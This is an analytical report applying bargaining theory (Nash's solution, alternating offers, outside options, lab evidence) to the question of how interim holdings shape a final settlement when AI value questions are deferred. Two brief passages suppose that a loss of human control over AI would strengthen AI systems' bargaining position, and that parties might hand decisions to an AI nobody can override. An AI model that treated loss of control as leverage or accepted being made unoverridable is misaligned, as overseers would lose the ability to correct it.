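# The disagreement point and the status quo baseline while AI value questions are deferred

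## Deferring value questions, and the basic theory of bargaining

Deferring a value question means leaving it open for someone to decide later. Very capable AI raises large value questions, such as how humanity should use the resources of space, what rights AI systems should have, and which values the most powerful systems should serve. Some philosophers and AI researchers propose leaving these to later deliberation by people, AIs or both. The deferral period runs from the decision to postpone to the final settlement, which is the agreement or decision that fixes who gets what, or which values guide powerful AI.

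While value questions are deferred, people and organisations still run the data centres, collect the income and command the armed forces. The holdings, rights and decision powers that stay in force during this period make up the interim baseline. Bargaining theory, a branch of game theory, studies how parties divide the gains from an agreement. In its standard models, the division depends on what each party would have without an agreement, so deferring the value questions may already partly determine how they are settled.

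The main reason for waiting is ignorance. The philosopher William MacAskill gives evidence of this in *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Since Plato, he writes, people have confidently designed perfect societies that their descendants found plainly wrong, and he expects today's designs to fare no better. He said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that even as a moral philosopher he had "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like.

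Twenty years earlier, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had a further reason for deferring value questions. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wanted to give people alive now no motive to fight over what a powerful AI should pursue. Deferral then helps keep the peace, but only to the extent that nobody expects the interim arrangement to bias the result.

### Three proposals

The best known of these ideas is the long reflection, which MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have both promoted. It is a stable state of the world, safe from calamity, in which people debate the nature of the good life and work out what the most flourishing society would be. In *The Precipice*, Ord makes it the second of three phases in a strategy for humanity. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of permanent catastrophe is low and stays low, then reflects, and then sets about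 achieving its potential. This sequence doesn't specify who owns or commands what during the reflection, since risk could be low under one dominant power or among a hundred evenly matched ones.

Viatopia, the subject of MacAskill's January 2026 essay, is a society that is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. Such a society is not itself the goal, and the long reflection is one candidate. In the notes to a forum version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) counts a society as a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today. He also drops the word "long" because superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans in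 every domain, could do so much thinking that the reflection might take little calendar time.

MacAskill's provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low catastrophic risk and the ability to avoid war and to trade. It also includes keeping options open, collective deliberation in which better arguments win over time, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these structures. The list doesn't specify who would own the abundance or who would have a vote in collective decisions. One reader, David Mathers, commented on the forum version that he found no reference to the concentration of power or wealth. That is nearly right, though MacAskill comes close to the subject in two notes. In one, he allows for the view that a future reached through a bad process, such as a dictator seizing power and then ruling benevolently, could not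 count as near-best. In the other, he reports an argument by the technologist Eric Drexler that AI-driven abundance would be so great that most people should care far more about its happening at all, with some share for them, than about enlarging their share.

Ord came close to making this point about distribution in the same comment thread. Another reader had suggested, based on two standard theorems of welfare economics, that well-regulated markets could be the path to viatopia. Ord replied that the first theorem guarantees only an outcome that nobody can improve on without hurting someone else, and that such an outcome can still leave billions in poverty. Under the second, markets can reach any efficient outcome, including the best one, but only after a transfer of wealth, which may have to be massive and often accounts for most of the improvement. If a deferral period runs on markets,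 the initial distribution of wealth therefore carries over into it unless somebody changes it.

MacAskill promised later essays on what viatopia would look like concretely. Authority comes up in his other work, including a series on an international project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence) that Forethought published the same month. One piece in the series is on world government. This report discusses the interim treaty for such a project later, with the other provisional agreements.

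The third proposal has an AI do the reflecting. An early version is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. An AI would model human minds in detail and estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had developed further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of the wishes as well as on numbers, so a muddled preference held by 60% of humanity could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. Blocking an action would take less consensus than directing one. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a first step, whose main job would be to work out what humanity wants to replace it with. He hoped it would give people "a breathing space to grow up".

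Yudkowsky is far more explicit than MacAskill about authority. In his proposal, the programmers get no larger vote than anybody else. They may switch the system off before its irrevocable launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" to look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no, but they may not steer the outcome. He would let them try perhaps three versions of the procedure, which he equates with 1.6 bits of influence over the future. The starting population is the billions of humans alive today, and the extrapolated majority decides in the next round whether to admit chimpanzees. He also worried that the programmers' first design would be too hard to leave behind if people had to compromise even over the rules for changing the rules.

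Yudkowsky says much less about property. He lists abandoning private property among the things a future humanity might do that would shock people today. He also feared that a selfish majority might vote for a rule letting whoever controls computing power do anything with it, including torturing the minds they create. Both are possible outputs of the process, but he gives no rule for who keeps what before the output arrives. The off switch does imply that the fallback is the existing world with its existing owners, since he writes that humanity is no worse off than before if the programmers refuse to launch.

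Bargaining theory is relevant to these schemes only if the deliberators still disagree at the end, or still want shares for themselves. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements, though he accepted that humanity might turn out to want nothing coherent. Wei Dai, another commenter on MacAskill's essay, is more doubtful. People disagree strongly even about which arguments are better, and he thinks overcoming this would take a breakthrough in philosophical method so convincing that everyone ends up accepting it. Without such a breakthrough, the parties will at some point turn from persuasion to dividing things up.

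### Nash's bargaining problem

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can gain by cooperating in more than one way. Two states negotiating over trade are in this position, as are an employer and a union. Nash assumes that both are highly rational and equally skilled at bargaining, that each knows the other's preferences, and that neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. The last assumption is a strong one for parties with powerful AI. Where it fails, a party may try to worsen the other's fallback before talks begin.

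A utility function represents each person's preferences by assigning a number to every outcome, so that a coin toss between two outcomes gets the average of their numbers. The zero and unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

Two objects then describe the whole problem. The feasible set contains every pair of utilities (u1, u2) that some agreement would give the parties. It is convex because they can always agree to a lottery between two agreements. The disagreement point d = (d1, d2) is the pair they get if they agree on nothing. Nash chose utility scales that put d at (0, 0), while later authors write d explicitly.

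Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a country negotiating with the European Union over the tariff it will charge on EU goods while it joins. If the talks fail, the country keeps its present tariff and stays outside. Kıbrıs points out that an agreement in the model needs everyone's consent, but any one party can bring about the disagreement point, d, by refusing. So no party will accept less than it would get at d, and a party that would do well at d can refuse many proposals.

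Nash asked what a solution would look like if it met a few general conditions. In the now standard form there are four:

- Efficiency. The parties do not stop at one agreement when another would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry. If the problem looks the same from both sides, both get the same.
- Independence of scale. Changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility numbers does not change the actual agreement.
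- Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the parties would choose some agreement from a large set, they still choose it after other options drop out.

Only one solution meets all four. It is the agreement, among those at least as good as d for both sides, that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible:

(u1 − d1)(u2 − d2)

To prove this, choose the utility scales so that d is at (0, 0) and the point with the largest product is at (1, 1). No feasible point can then have utilities adding up to more than 2, because some mixture of that point and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, which is the maximum. So the feasible set fits inside a symmetric region whose upper edge is the line u1 + u2 = 2. In that region, symmetry and efficiency pick out (1, 1). Shrinking the region back to the original set removes only options that the parties had not chosen, so (1, 1) remains the solution.

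Nash illustrates the solution with a barter. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box; Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat; and each values the nine things differently. In the solution, Bill gives Jack everything except the box and receives the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill's utility rises from 12 to 24, and Jack's from 6 to 11. If the pen, which Bill values at 10 and Jack at 1, had belonged to Bill from the start, the objects and their values to each person would be the same, but the disagreement point would be (22, 5). Maximizing the product again would then give Bill 26.5 and Jack 9.5. Bill ends up with the pen in both versions, but in the second he doesn't have to trade anything for it.

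### Splitting the difference

The formula becomes very simple when two parties divide a fixed total S and each values every unit of it equally. The surplus, which is what agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs, is R = S − d1 − d2. If party 1 gains g over its disagreement payoff, party 2 gains the remainder, R − g, and the product to maximise is g(R − g). This is zero when either side takes the whole surplus and largest halfway between, at g = R/2. Each party therefore receives

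d_i + (S − d1 − d2)/2

Each bargainer first gets its own disagreement payoff, and they split the rest equally. Nash likewise concluded that two bargainers who can pay each other in money make the same profit.

Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, illustrates the rule with a house sale. The seller values the house at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. If the deal fell through, the seller would make £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000, so only £10,000 of the £20,000 gain is open to negotiation. Splitting that £10,000 equally gives a price of £58,000. If the seller's fallback profit were £8,000 instead, the same rule would give a price of £60,500.

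Take a total of 100 and a disagreement point of (50, 10). The surplus is 40, each side gains 20, and the parties end with 70 and 30. Other disagreement points give other results:

| d1 | d2 | Surplus | Party 1 receives | Party 2 receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| 30 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 70 | 30 |

The last row gives the same division as the first, because only the difference between d1 and d2 matters. Party 1's payoff can be written as S/2 + (d1 − d2)/2, so a party gains half a unit for every unit added to its own fallback or taken from its opponent's. Because both parties gain equally from the settlement, the gap between them is 40 both before and after it.

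If the total is large enough, the difference between the parties' shares can become trivial relative to it. With the same disagreement point and a total of 10,000, the parties receive 5,020 and 4,980. This roughly illustrates Drexler's argument, and it is the best reason for thinking that interim holdings hardly matter. The argument depends on the fallbacks staying small while the total grows. If the fallbacks grow in proportion to the total, to 5,000 and 1,000, the parties receive 7,000 and 3,000, the same proportions as in the original division.

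The equal split depends on assumptions that real parties may not meet. In one version of Kıbrıs's tariff example, both sides have linear payoffs and settle on a tariff of one half. If the candidate country is more risk-averse and the disagreement payoffs stay at zero, the tariff falls to one third, which is worse for the candidate. The parties may also differ in bargaining skill. If party 1 has a bargaining weight p between 0 and 1, it takes the fraction p of the surplus instead of half. In all these cases, the model still measures gains from d.

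The choice of d also affects the outcome under some rules other than Nash's, one of whose axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, has long been controversial. Kıbrıs reviews two well-known rivals that give the same answer as Nash's rule when parties divide a fixed total linearly. Both measure gains from d: the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each side the same proportion of the most it could gain, and the egalitarian rule gives each side the same gain. The utilitarian rule, which maximises the sum of payoffs, ignores d, but it can assign a party less than that party would get by refusing.

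Kıbrıs also distinguishes two uses of such rules. Nash meant his to describe what rational bargainers will do. Others read it as advice to an arbitrator, a use open to the moral objection that it rewards whoever was strong to begin with. As a description, it probably overstates the effect of d, at least in the laboratory. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had experimental subjects earn their disagreement payoffs, and about a quarter of the time one bargainer's disagreement payoff exceeded half the amount at stake. The subjects still responded less to their bargaining positions than the theory predicts, a recurring puzzle in such experiments. It is hard to say whether governments or AI companies would show the same restraint over much larger stakes.

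All of these rules take d as given. Whoever applies the model has to work out what would happen without an agreement and what each party would get. This is easy for the tariff talks, because the old tariff would stay and the country would not join. It is harder when the parties have deferred the largest questions about the future. "No agreement" could then mean that they keep talking under the interim baseline, that the talks collapse, or that one side leaves and acts alone, and each outcome would give them different payoffs. It is therefore unclear which facts about the deferral period determine d.

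## Interim payoffs, breakdown and outside options

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, worked out which payoffs belong in Nash's formula as the disagreement point. They built two models of negotiation as a sequence of offers. In one, the parties settle because they prefer to agree sooner rather than later, and in the other because the talks might collapse. Both models lead to Nash's solution, but with different disagreement points.

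Applying the result requires separating three payoffs that people often lump together as "what you get if talks fail". The interim payoff is what a party receives per year while talks continue without agreement. The breakdown payoff is what it receives if an event that neither side chose ends the talks for good. The outside option is what it can get by choosing to leave.

Suppose one party, a state or a company, runs most of the world's data centres, another party represents everyone else, and the two have put off deciding how to use the resources of space. While the question stays open, the first party keeps the income from its data centres and the power to decide what they compute, which make up most of its interim payoff. Losing control of AI systems would be a breakdown. If the first party quit the talks and sent out its own probes to claim whatever they reached, it would be taking its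 outside option. War would be a breakdown if it grew out of an accident, but an outside option if one side started it because it expected to do better that way than in the talks.

### The alternating-offers game

Both models build on a game that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, compare it to haggling in a bazaar. Two players have to divide a pie of size 1:

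1. Player 1 proposes a division.
2. Player 2 accepts, which ends the game, or refuses.
3. After a refusal, a fixed amount of time passes. Player 2 then makes a proposal, and player 1 accepts or refuses.
4. The players go on taking turns for as long as they like. If they never agree, both get nothing.

A refused offer no longer binds either player. The players are impatient, so a share of the pie that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction δ of the same share now.

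The solution rules out empty threats. Player 1 might threaten to reject anything less than 90% of the pie, but player 2 can ignore this if player 1 would do better by accepting a smaller offer once it was made. Game theorists call this kind of solution a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that at every point in the game, neither player could gain by changing only its own strategy from then on.

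To find the split, suppose that whoever is proposing can always get a share x. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and gets x one round later, which is worth δx today. The current proposer therefore has to offer δx and has no reason to offer more. It keeps 1 − δx, which must equal x, so x = 1/(1 + δ). If δ is 0.9, the proposer gets about 53% and the responder, who accepts the first offer, gets about 47%.

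An argument by the economists Avner Shaked and John Sutton shows that there is no other equilibrium. Let M be the most a proposer could get in any equilibrium, and m the least. Refusing is worth at most δM to the responder, so m is at least 1 − δM. Refusing is also worth at least δm, so M is at most 1 − δm. Subtracting the first bound from the second gives M − m ≤ δ(M − m). Since δ is less than 1, M and m must be equal.

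The proposer has an advantage because refusing an offer causes delay. As the time between offers shrinks, δ approaches 1 and the shares of equally patient players approach one half, so it stops mattering who goes first. Each player's impatience still matters. Vartiainen (2012) shows in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* that if the players discount the future at yearly rates r1 and r2, player 1's share approaches r2/(r1 + r2). With rates of 2% and 6%, the more patient player gets three quarters of the pie.

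Smith's unfinished draft *Rethinking Bargaining Theory* (1998) criticizes the game as a picture of real bargaining, objecting that if making an offer were an advantage, negotiators would rush to make one. In Smith's alternative, each side waits for the other to concede, delays are normal and parties sometimes refuse serious offers. This model is more realistic but, unlike the game, does not predict a single division.

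Rubinstein's prediction of immediate agreement seems especially odd for a deferral that might last for decades. The parties to a deferral are waiting, at least in principle, because they want to think first, not because they are holding out for better terms. The game better describes the talks that come afterwards, when the parties know what they want and still disagree. In those talks, the interim payoff is what each party would go on receiving if the deferral continued.

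The number of players is a more serious limitation. Binmore and colleagues show that with three reasonably patient players, every division of the pie is an equilibrium. Players will keep to any division if they expect whoever departs from it to get nothing in the next round. Assuming that players ignore the history of the talks restores a unique answer, but governments and companies remember who did what. The calculations below therefore suit negotiations between two blocs much better than a conference of fifty states and a dozen AI companies.

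### When waiting is costly

Players in Rubinstein's model receive nothing until they agree, but parties to a deferral do receive something. Binmore and colleagues explain how to adapt the model. When the parties bargain over a flow of payments, such as a wage, the disagreement payoffs are the flows they receive during the dispute.

Suppose the earlier total of 100 is now a yearly flow, of which party 1 receives 50 and party 2 receives 10 until they settle. The remaining 40 is the value of what they can't do without an agreement, such as using resources both have promised to leave alone. Both discount the future at about 4% a year, and offers are one year apart, so δ is 0.96.

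If party 2 refuses an offer, it still gets its 10 during the following year. It loses only a year of whatever it would have gained on top of that. The parties are therefore playing Rubinstein's game over the surplus of 40. The proposer gains 40/1.96, or about 20.4, and the responder gains 19.6. Party 1 ends up with 70.4 if it makes the first offer and 69.6 if party 2 does. In both cases the product of the two gains is about 399.8, just below the maximum of 400 reached at Nash's solution. If the parties exchange offers every day instead of every year, the result is almost exactly (70, 30), which is Nash's solution with the interim payoffs as the disagreement point.

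Party 1's interim income matters even though the settlement replaces it, because it determines how much party 1 would lose by refusing an offer. If party 2 proposed an equal split, party 1 could comfortably refuse. It already receives 50, so it would lose nothing by waiting another year, while party 2 would lose 40. At (70, 30), each side would lose 20 by waiting, so neither would be under more pressure than the other to settle.

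During a deferral period, then, the yearly benefit a party draws from its holdings is what counts. A company may own an enormous number of chips, but they add little to its interim payoff if the interim rules stop it from running them, and a lot if the rules allow it to run them for profit. Two deferral agreements that leave ownership untouched could therefore lead to quite different final settlements.

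### When the talks might collapse

In the other model, the players don't mind waiting, but each refused offer ends the talks for good with probability p. Binmore and colleagues show that the equations keep the same form. The probability that the talks continue, 1 − p, replaces the discount factor, and the players measure their gains from the breakdown payoffs.

If the total is still 100 but a breakdown leaves each party with 20 a year, the surplus is now 60. If p is 1%, the proposer gains 60/1.99, or about 30.2, so it gets 50.2 and the responder gets 49.8. As p shrinks, the division approaches (50, 50). Party 1's interim income of 50 no longer affects the result, because the parties don't discount the future and a few years of extra income are negligible compared with the endless income that follows a settlement.

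Here aversion to risk, rather than impatience, weakens a party, as in the tariff example. Parties with the same attitude to risk would still divide the 100 equally if losing control of AI left both with 0 instead of 20, although they would have much more to lose. But if breakdown means a war that party 1 expects to win, leaving it with 60 and party 2 with nothing, the settlement is (80, 20), which is better for party 1 than the 70 it got when waiting was the only pressure. So a risk of collapse doesn't necessarily help the weaker side. If AI systems were one of the parties, an accidental loss of human control could be a disaster for the humans and a very good outcome for the AI systems, which would strengthen the AI systems' bargaining position even if they did nothing to cause it.

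### Combining the two

Most parties would both dislike waiting and worry that negotiations might collapse. Binmore and colleagues give a general rule for this case, which is that the disagreement point is whatever the parties would get if they never agreed. Their formula sets the interim payoff to zero, but a nonzero payoff is easy to add.

Let r be the yearly discount rate, the same for both parties, and h the yearly rate at which talks break down. Express every payoff as a yearly flow, and let d_i be the constant flow that would be worth as much to party i as never agreeing. Consider a very short period of length t. The interim payoff during that period contributes a share rt of the total value. There is a chance ht that the talks collapse, which leaves the party with its breakdown payoff. Otherwise the party is back where it started, with a prospect worth d_i. So

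d_i = rt × interim_i + ht × breakdown_i + (1 − rt − ht) × d_i

Solving for d_i gives

d_i = (r × interim_i + h × breakdown_i)/(r + h)

The disagreement point, d, is an average of the interim and breakdown payoffs, weighted by the discount rate and the breakdown rate respectively. Refusing an offer shrinks both parties' gains over d by the same proportion, so they still split the surplus equally.

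Take interim payoffs of (50, 10), breakdown payoffs of (20, 20), a discount rate of 4% and a breakdown rate of 1%. For party 1, d is (0.04 × 50 + 0.01 × 20)/0.05 = 44. For party 2, it is (0.04 × 10 + 0.01 × 20)/0.05 = 12. The surplus is 44, each party gains 22, and the settlement is (66, 34). Other breakdown rates give:

| Breakdown rate per year | Weight on interim payoffs | Disagreement point | Settlement |
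|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | (50, 10) | (70, 30) |
| 1% | 80% | (44, 12) | (66, 34) |
| 4% | 50% | (35, 15) | (60, 40) |
| 16% | 20% | (26, 18) | (54, 46) |

The discount rate and the breakdown rate affect the disagreement point only through their ratio, so very patient parties should care little about who earns what during the deferral period. Someone who gives future generations almost the same weight as the present has a discount rate close to zero. If both parties discount at 0.1% a year, even a 1% breakdown rate puts about 91% of the weight on the breakdown payoffs, and the settlement is close to (52, 48).

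Patient parties should still care about who controls the weapons, because patience makes the settlement depend less on interim income and more on any advantage a party would have in a breakdown. If the same data centres that earn party 1 its income would also win it a war, so that the breakdown payoffs are (60, 0), the patient parties settle at about (79, 21).

The formula also assumes that a settlement removes the risk of breakdown. This is plausible for a war over the question under negotiation, but less so for the loss of control over AI, which could happen as easily after a settlement as before. If the settlement left the risk and its consequences unchanged, each party would face the same breakdown payoffs with or without it, and these would cancel out of the comparison. The interim payoffs alone would then be the disagreement point, and the settlement would return to (70, 30) for as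 long as it lasted. So h should include only the risk that a settlement would remove.

If the parties have different discount rates, they no longer share the surplus equally. Binmore and colleagues find that each party's bargaining weight is proportional to 1/(r_i + h), where r_i is the party's discount rate and h is the rate at which talks break down. With discount rates of 2% and 6% and no risk of breakdown, the more patient party gets 75% of the surplus. If talks break down at a rate of 10% a year, its share falls to 57%, because both parties now have a strong reason to hurry.

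### Outside options

Binmore and colleagues show that if a party can choose whether to use its outside option, the option has no effect unless it is worth more than the party would get by staying in the talks. It is therefore wrong to treat such an option as a baseline to which each party adds half of the surplus.

In the earlier case without any risk of breakdown, the parties settle at (70, 30). Giving party 2 the option to leave and receive 25 a year does not change this settlement, even though 25 is far more than its interim payoff of 10. If party 2 threatens to leave unless it gets more than 30, party 1 can refuse, because party 2 will still prefer staying for 30 to leaving with 25.

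If the outside option is worth 35, the threat is real, because party 2 would rather leave than accept 30. Party 1 has to offer 35 and keeps 65. It has no reason to offer more, since 35 is enough to keep party 2 at the table. Economists had often put outside options directly into Nash's formula as disagreement payoffs, which gives quite different answers:

| Party 2's outside option | Settlement under the outside option principle | Settlement if the option counts as party 2's disagreement payoff |
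|---|---|---|
| 25 | (70, 30) | (62.5, 37.5) |
| 35 | (65, 35) | (57.5, 42.5) |

The same reasoning applies to the stronger party. If party 1 could claim 60 a year by leaving the talks and settling space alone, its threat to leave would be empty, even though 60 is more than it receives in the meantime. If it could claim 75, the settlement would be (75, 25). If leaving would give both parties more than the bargain would, they would not reach an agreement. A party with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose its will on all others, has an outside option close to 100, which leaves little for the others to negotiate over.

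Whether a threat to leave is serious therefore depends on how the outside option compares with the settlement the party would otherwise get, and that settlement depends on everything else in the model. With a 1% breakdown rate, party 2 can expect 34 by staying, so an outside option of 32 has no effect, although it would have improved party 2's terms if there were no risk of breakdown. An outside option can also start to matter later if the holdings behind it grow.

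The principle depends on when a party can leave. In the standard version, a player can leave only after refusing an offer from the other side, so the other side always gets a last chance to keep it there. Shaked studied what happens if a player can leave immediately after the other side rejects the player's offer, as in a fast market where traders deal by telephone. The player can then present an offer as final, and the other side believes this in some equilibria but not in others. Sloof (2005), in *Opting Out*, tested the difference in the laboratory. The theory predicts that whoever makes the first offer gets much more in the telephone version, and the results agreed once Sloof allowed for subjects who dislike unequal outcomes. This suggests that a notice period before withdrawal could matter a great deal in a deferral agreement, because it gives the other parties time to respond with a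 better offer and so makes it harder to back an ultimatum with a weak outside option.

Another assumption is that nobody can make a binding commitment. Suppose party 2 could irrevocably commit to leaving for 25 unless it received 45, and that its departure would leave party 1 with 50. Party 1 would do better to concede the 45 and keep 55, even though party 2 would regret having to carry out the threat. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that people can often make such commitments. Making them might become easier if a party could hand the decision to an AI system it could not then override.

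Nash considered binding threats in a 1953 paper. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and the two threats together set the disagreement point. When the total is fixed, a party gains from any threat that hurts the other side more than itself. If party 1 could commit to a policy that would move the disagreement point from (50, 10) to (45, 0), it would raise its share from 70 to 72.5 without having to carry out the policy. With binding threats, the disagreement point may therefore be a situation that neither party has experienced or wants.

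### Laboratory evidence

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, tested the outside option principle against the conventional method of using outside options as disagreement payoffs. The principle predicted the subjects' agreements better than the conventional method did. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) found similar results when they compared several solutions with agreements reached in the laboratory. Equal division was the most common agreement. A rule called "deal-me-out" fitted best on average, while Nash's solution fitted poorly. Under deal-me-out, the parties split the total equally unless one of them could do better elsewhere, in which case that party gets the value of its alternative.

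Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, tested 32 versions of a bargaining game, using two values for each of five features: the discount factor, the probability of termination, the second player's outside option, whether a player could opt out unilaterally, and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's exact predictions. Subjects often failed to reach efficient outcomes, and players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted. Still, behaviour shifted between versions in the predicted direction, by 48% to 88% of the predicted amount, depending on which aspect of behaviour is measured.

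Two studies measure the effect of disagreement payoffs more directly. Anbarci and Feltovich (2013), in *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, tested whether real bargainers gain half a unit for each extra unit of their disagreement payoff, as the theory predicts. Subjects faced a new opponent each round. Both players knew the amount at stake and the disagreement payoffs, which the experimenters drew at random from between 5% and 45% of the total. Some subjects played a demand game, in which both players name a share at the same time and receive their disagreement payoffs if the demands exceed the total. Others could exchange proposals freely until time ran out.

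In the demand game, an extra unit of disagreement payoff raised a player's demand by only about 0.2 units, and the combined effect of both players' disagreement payoffs was about 40% of the predicted size. When players could exchange proposals freely, it was about 60%. Neither experience nor moderate changes in the stakes removed the gap. Risk aversion can't explain it, but a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs can. If a 60% response carried over to the running example, the parties would settle at (62, 38) instead of (70, 30).

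The later experiment by Anbarci and Feltovich suggests when this restraint disappears. The 176 subjects, in Aberdeen, earned their disagreement payoffs by converting strings of letters into numbers, at 15 pence per correct string, and then bargained over £10. One member of each pair got shorter strings and so often had a much better fallback. The restraint held in both games when neither player had earned more than £5. When one player had earned more than that and the players could exchange proposals freely, they exploited their positions almost fully. An equal split would have given the stronger player less than their fallback, so it was no longer an obvious compromise.

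The outside option principle predicts part of this pattern. In the version with free proposals, either player could end the talks at any time by clicking a button and take the disagreement payoffs. If the alternative was an equal split, a player would gain from doing this only if their disagreement payoff was more than half of the total. But the principle can't explain the whole pattern, because the response was weakest in the demand game, where players had no such button and incompatible demands led straight to the disagreement payoffs. The attraction of an equal split seems to have a separate effect.

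Equal division can persist even when it costs the stronger party money. Anbarci and Feltovich describe a 1982 experiment by the economists Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which one player could be sure of about 80% of the total without any agreement. Many pairs still divided the money equally. They bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, which probably made it embarrassing to insist on more.

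These experiments are a limited guide to a deferral period because Anbarci and Feltovich's subjects received their fallback payments only after the talks had ended. The results therefore bear on breakdown payoffs and outside options, not on how people bargain when one side collects a large income for every month that the talks continue. They do suggest a threshold at half of what is at stake. While the leading party's fallback is worth less than that, it would gain from an equal split, and concern for fairness may move the settlement towards one. Once the fallback is worth more, an equal split would leave the party worse off, and people in that position have generally been less willing to accept one when they could bargain anonymously.

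## Which state of affairs counts as the status quo

The parties to a deferral might try to fix their interim payoffs by agreeing to keep the status quo while they think. But "the status quo" could describe several arrangements that lead to quite different settlements.

In a hypothetical world with 100 units of compute, the processing power that AI systems run on, a compute-rich state holds 50 units, an AI company holds 40, a compute-poor state holds 10, and the majority of humanity holds none. These four parties defer the AI value questions and start negotiating ten years later, when the world could have 300 units.

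### Six baselines

"Keep the status quo" could mean any of the following:

- Frozen amounts. Everyone keeps what they hold today, and nobody builds more until the settlement.
- Frozen shares. The total may grow, but each party keeps its present percentage. A party that builds faster than the others has to hand over the excess.
- Frozen rules. Today's laws on property, trade and investment stay in force, and whoever builds or buys compute under them keeps it.
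- The existing path. Each party gets what it would have had if nobody had decided to defer, including the effects of any changes in the rules that were already on the way.
- Equal allotments. Everyone starts the deferral period with the same amount, to use or trade as they like.
- A neutral zero. The parties count their gains from a point where nobody has anything, or from the worst outcome imaginable, whether or not either would really follow from a failure to agree.

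To compare these baselines, suppose a final settlement would create benefits worth 400 units, all four parties must consent to it, and each values every unit equally. If there is no risk of breakdown, Nash's rule gives each party its interim payoff plus a quarter of the surplus. With four players, the figures below only show how the rule responds to the baseline and are not a forecast.

Some baselines need further assumptions. Under frozen rules, the company reinvests its income and grows fastest. On the existing path, the rich state had been about to tax the company's data centres to provide computing for people without any, and about to let the poor state buy more chips. The rich state has 10% of humanity, including the company's staff and owners, the poor state has 30%, and the other 60% live elsewhere.

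| Baseline | Interim payoffs (rich state, poor state, company, people without holdings) | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen amounts | (50, 10, 40, 0) | (125, 85, 115, 75) |
| Frozen shares | (150, 30, 120, 0) | (175, 55, 145, 25) |
| Frozen rules | (120, 15, 165, 0) | (145, 40, 190, 25) |
| Existing path | (130, 30, 125, 15) | (155, 55, 150, 40) |
| Equal allotments, per party | (75, 75, 75, 75) | (100, 100, 100, 100) |
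| Equal allotments, per person | (30, 90, 0, 180) | (55, 115, 25, 205) |
| Neutral zero | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (100, 100, 100, 100) |

Frozen amounts and frozen shares are identical on the first day, but the people without holdings end up with three times as much under frozen amounts. Under frozen amounts, nobody can build until the settlement, so all later capacity is part of the surplus, which the four parties divide equally. Under frozen shares, most of that capacity already belongs to the present holders when the talks begin. The rich state, the largest holder at the start, does best under frozen shares. However, frozen amounts leave everyone without 200 units of capacity while they wait, and somebody has to check that nobody is building in secret.

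Frozen rules favour whoever grows fastest under them, which here is the company, although they may look like the most neutral choice because nobody interferes with anyone. The company gains 45 units compared with frozen shares, 30 from the rich state and 15 from the poor one. The effect of a rule can also change while its wording stays the same. For example, a law that lets a firm own whatever its machines produce is worth far more to the firm once the machines can do all the work.

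The existing path is the hardest baseline to apply because nobody can observe it. The poor state would say that the chip sales were certain to go ahead, and the rich state would say that it had been about to cancel them. Both claims are forecasts, so this baseline favours whichever state makes the more convincing one. If the world had been heading for a war, the existing path would include it, and everyone's baseline would be lower.

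Equal allotments require a decision about whether to divide by party or by person. The company gets 100 under the first method and 25 under the second. Neither is a status quo in the ordinary sense, since somebody would have to redistribute compute before the deferral period began. In this example, an equal allotment per party leads to the same settlement as the neutral zero, because the four parties' fallbacks are equal in both cases. The parties' positions during the talks would still differ, because a party with an allotment has 75 units if it refuses an offer.

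A neutral zero is usually only an accounting convention. A company that would have 165 units without an agreement has no reason to bargain as though it would have none. Zero could describe its actual position only if some authority halted all activity until the parties agreed. Otherwise, it is a tool for an arbitrator, who can measure gains from any point that seems fair.

### Defaults in a moral parliament

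Moral philosophers have had to choose a baseline where no real fallback exists. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Cotton-Barratt and Greaves (2023) treat a person who is unsure which moral theory is right as a group of negotiators, each committed to one theory. There is no fact about what would happen if these negotiators failed to agree. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods*, quoting the two philosophers, explains that the task is simply to choose a disagreement point that makes the whole method work well.

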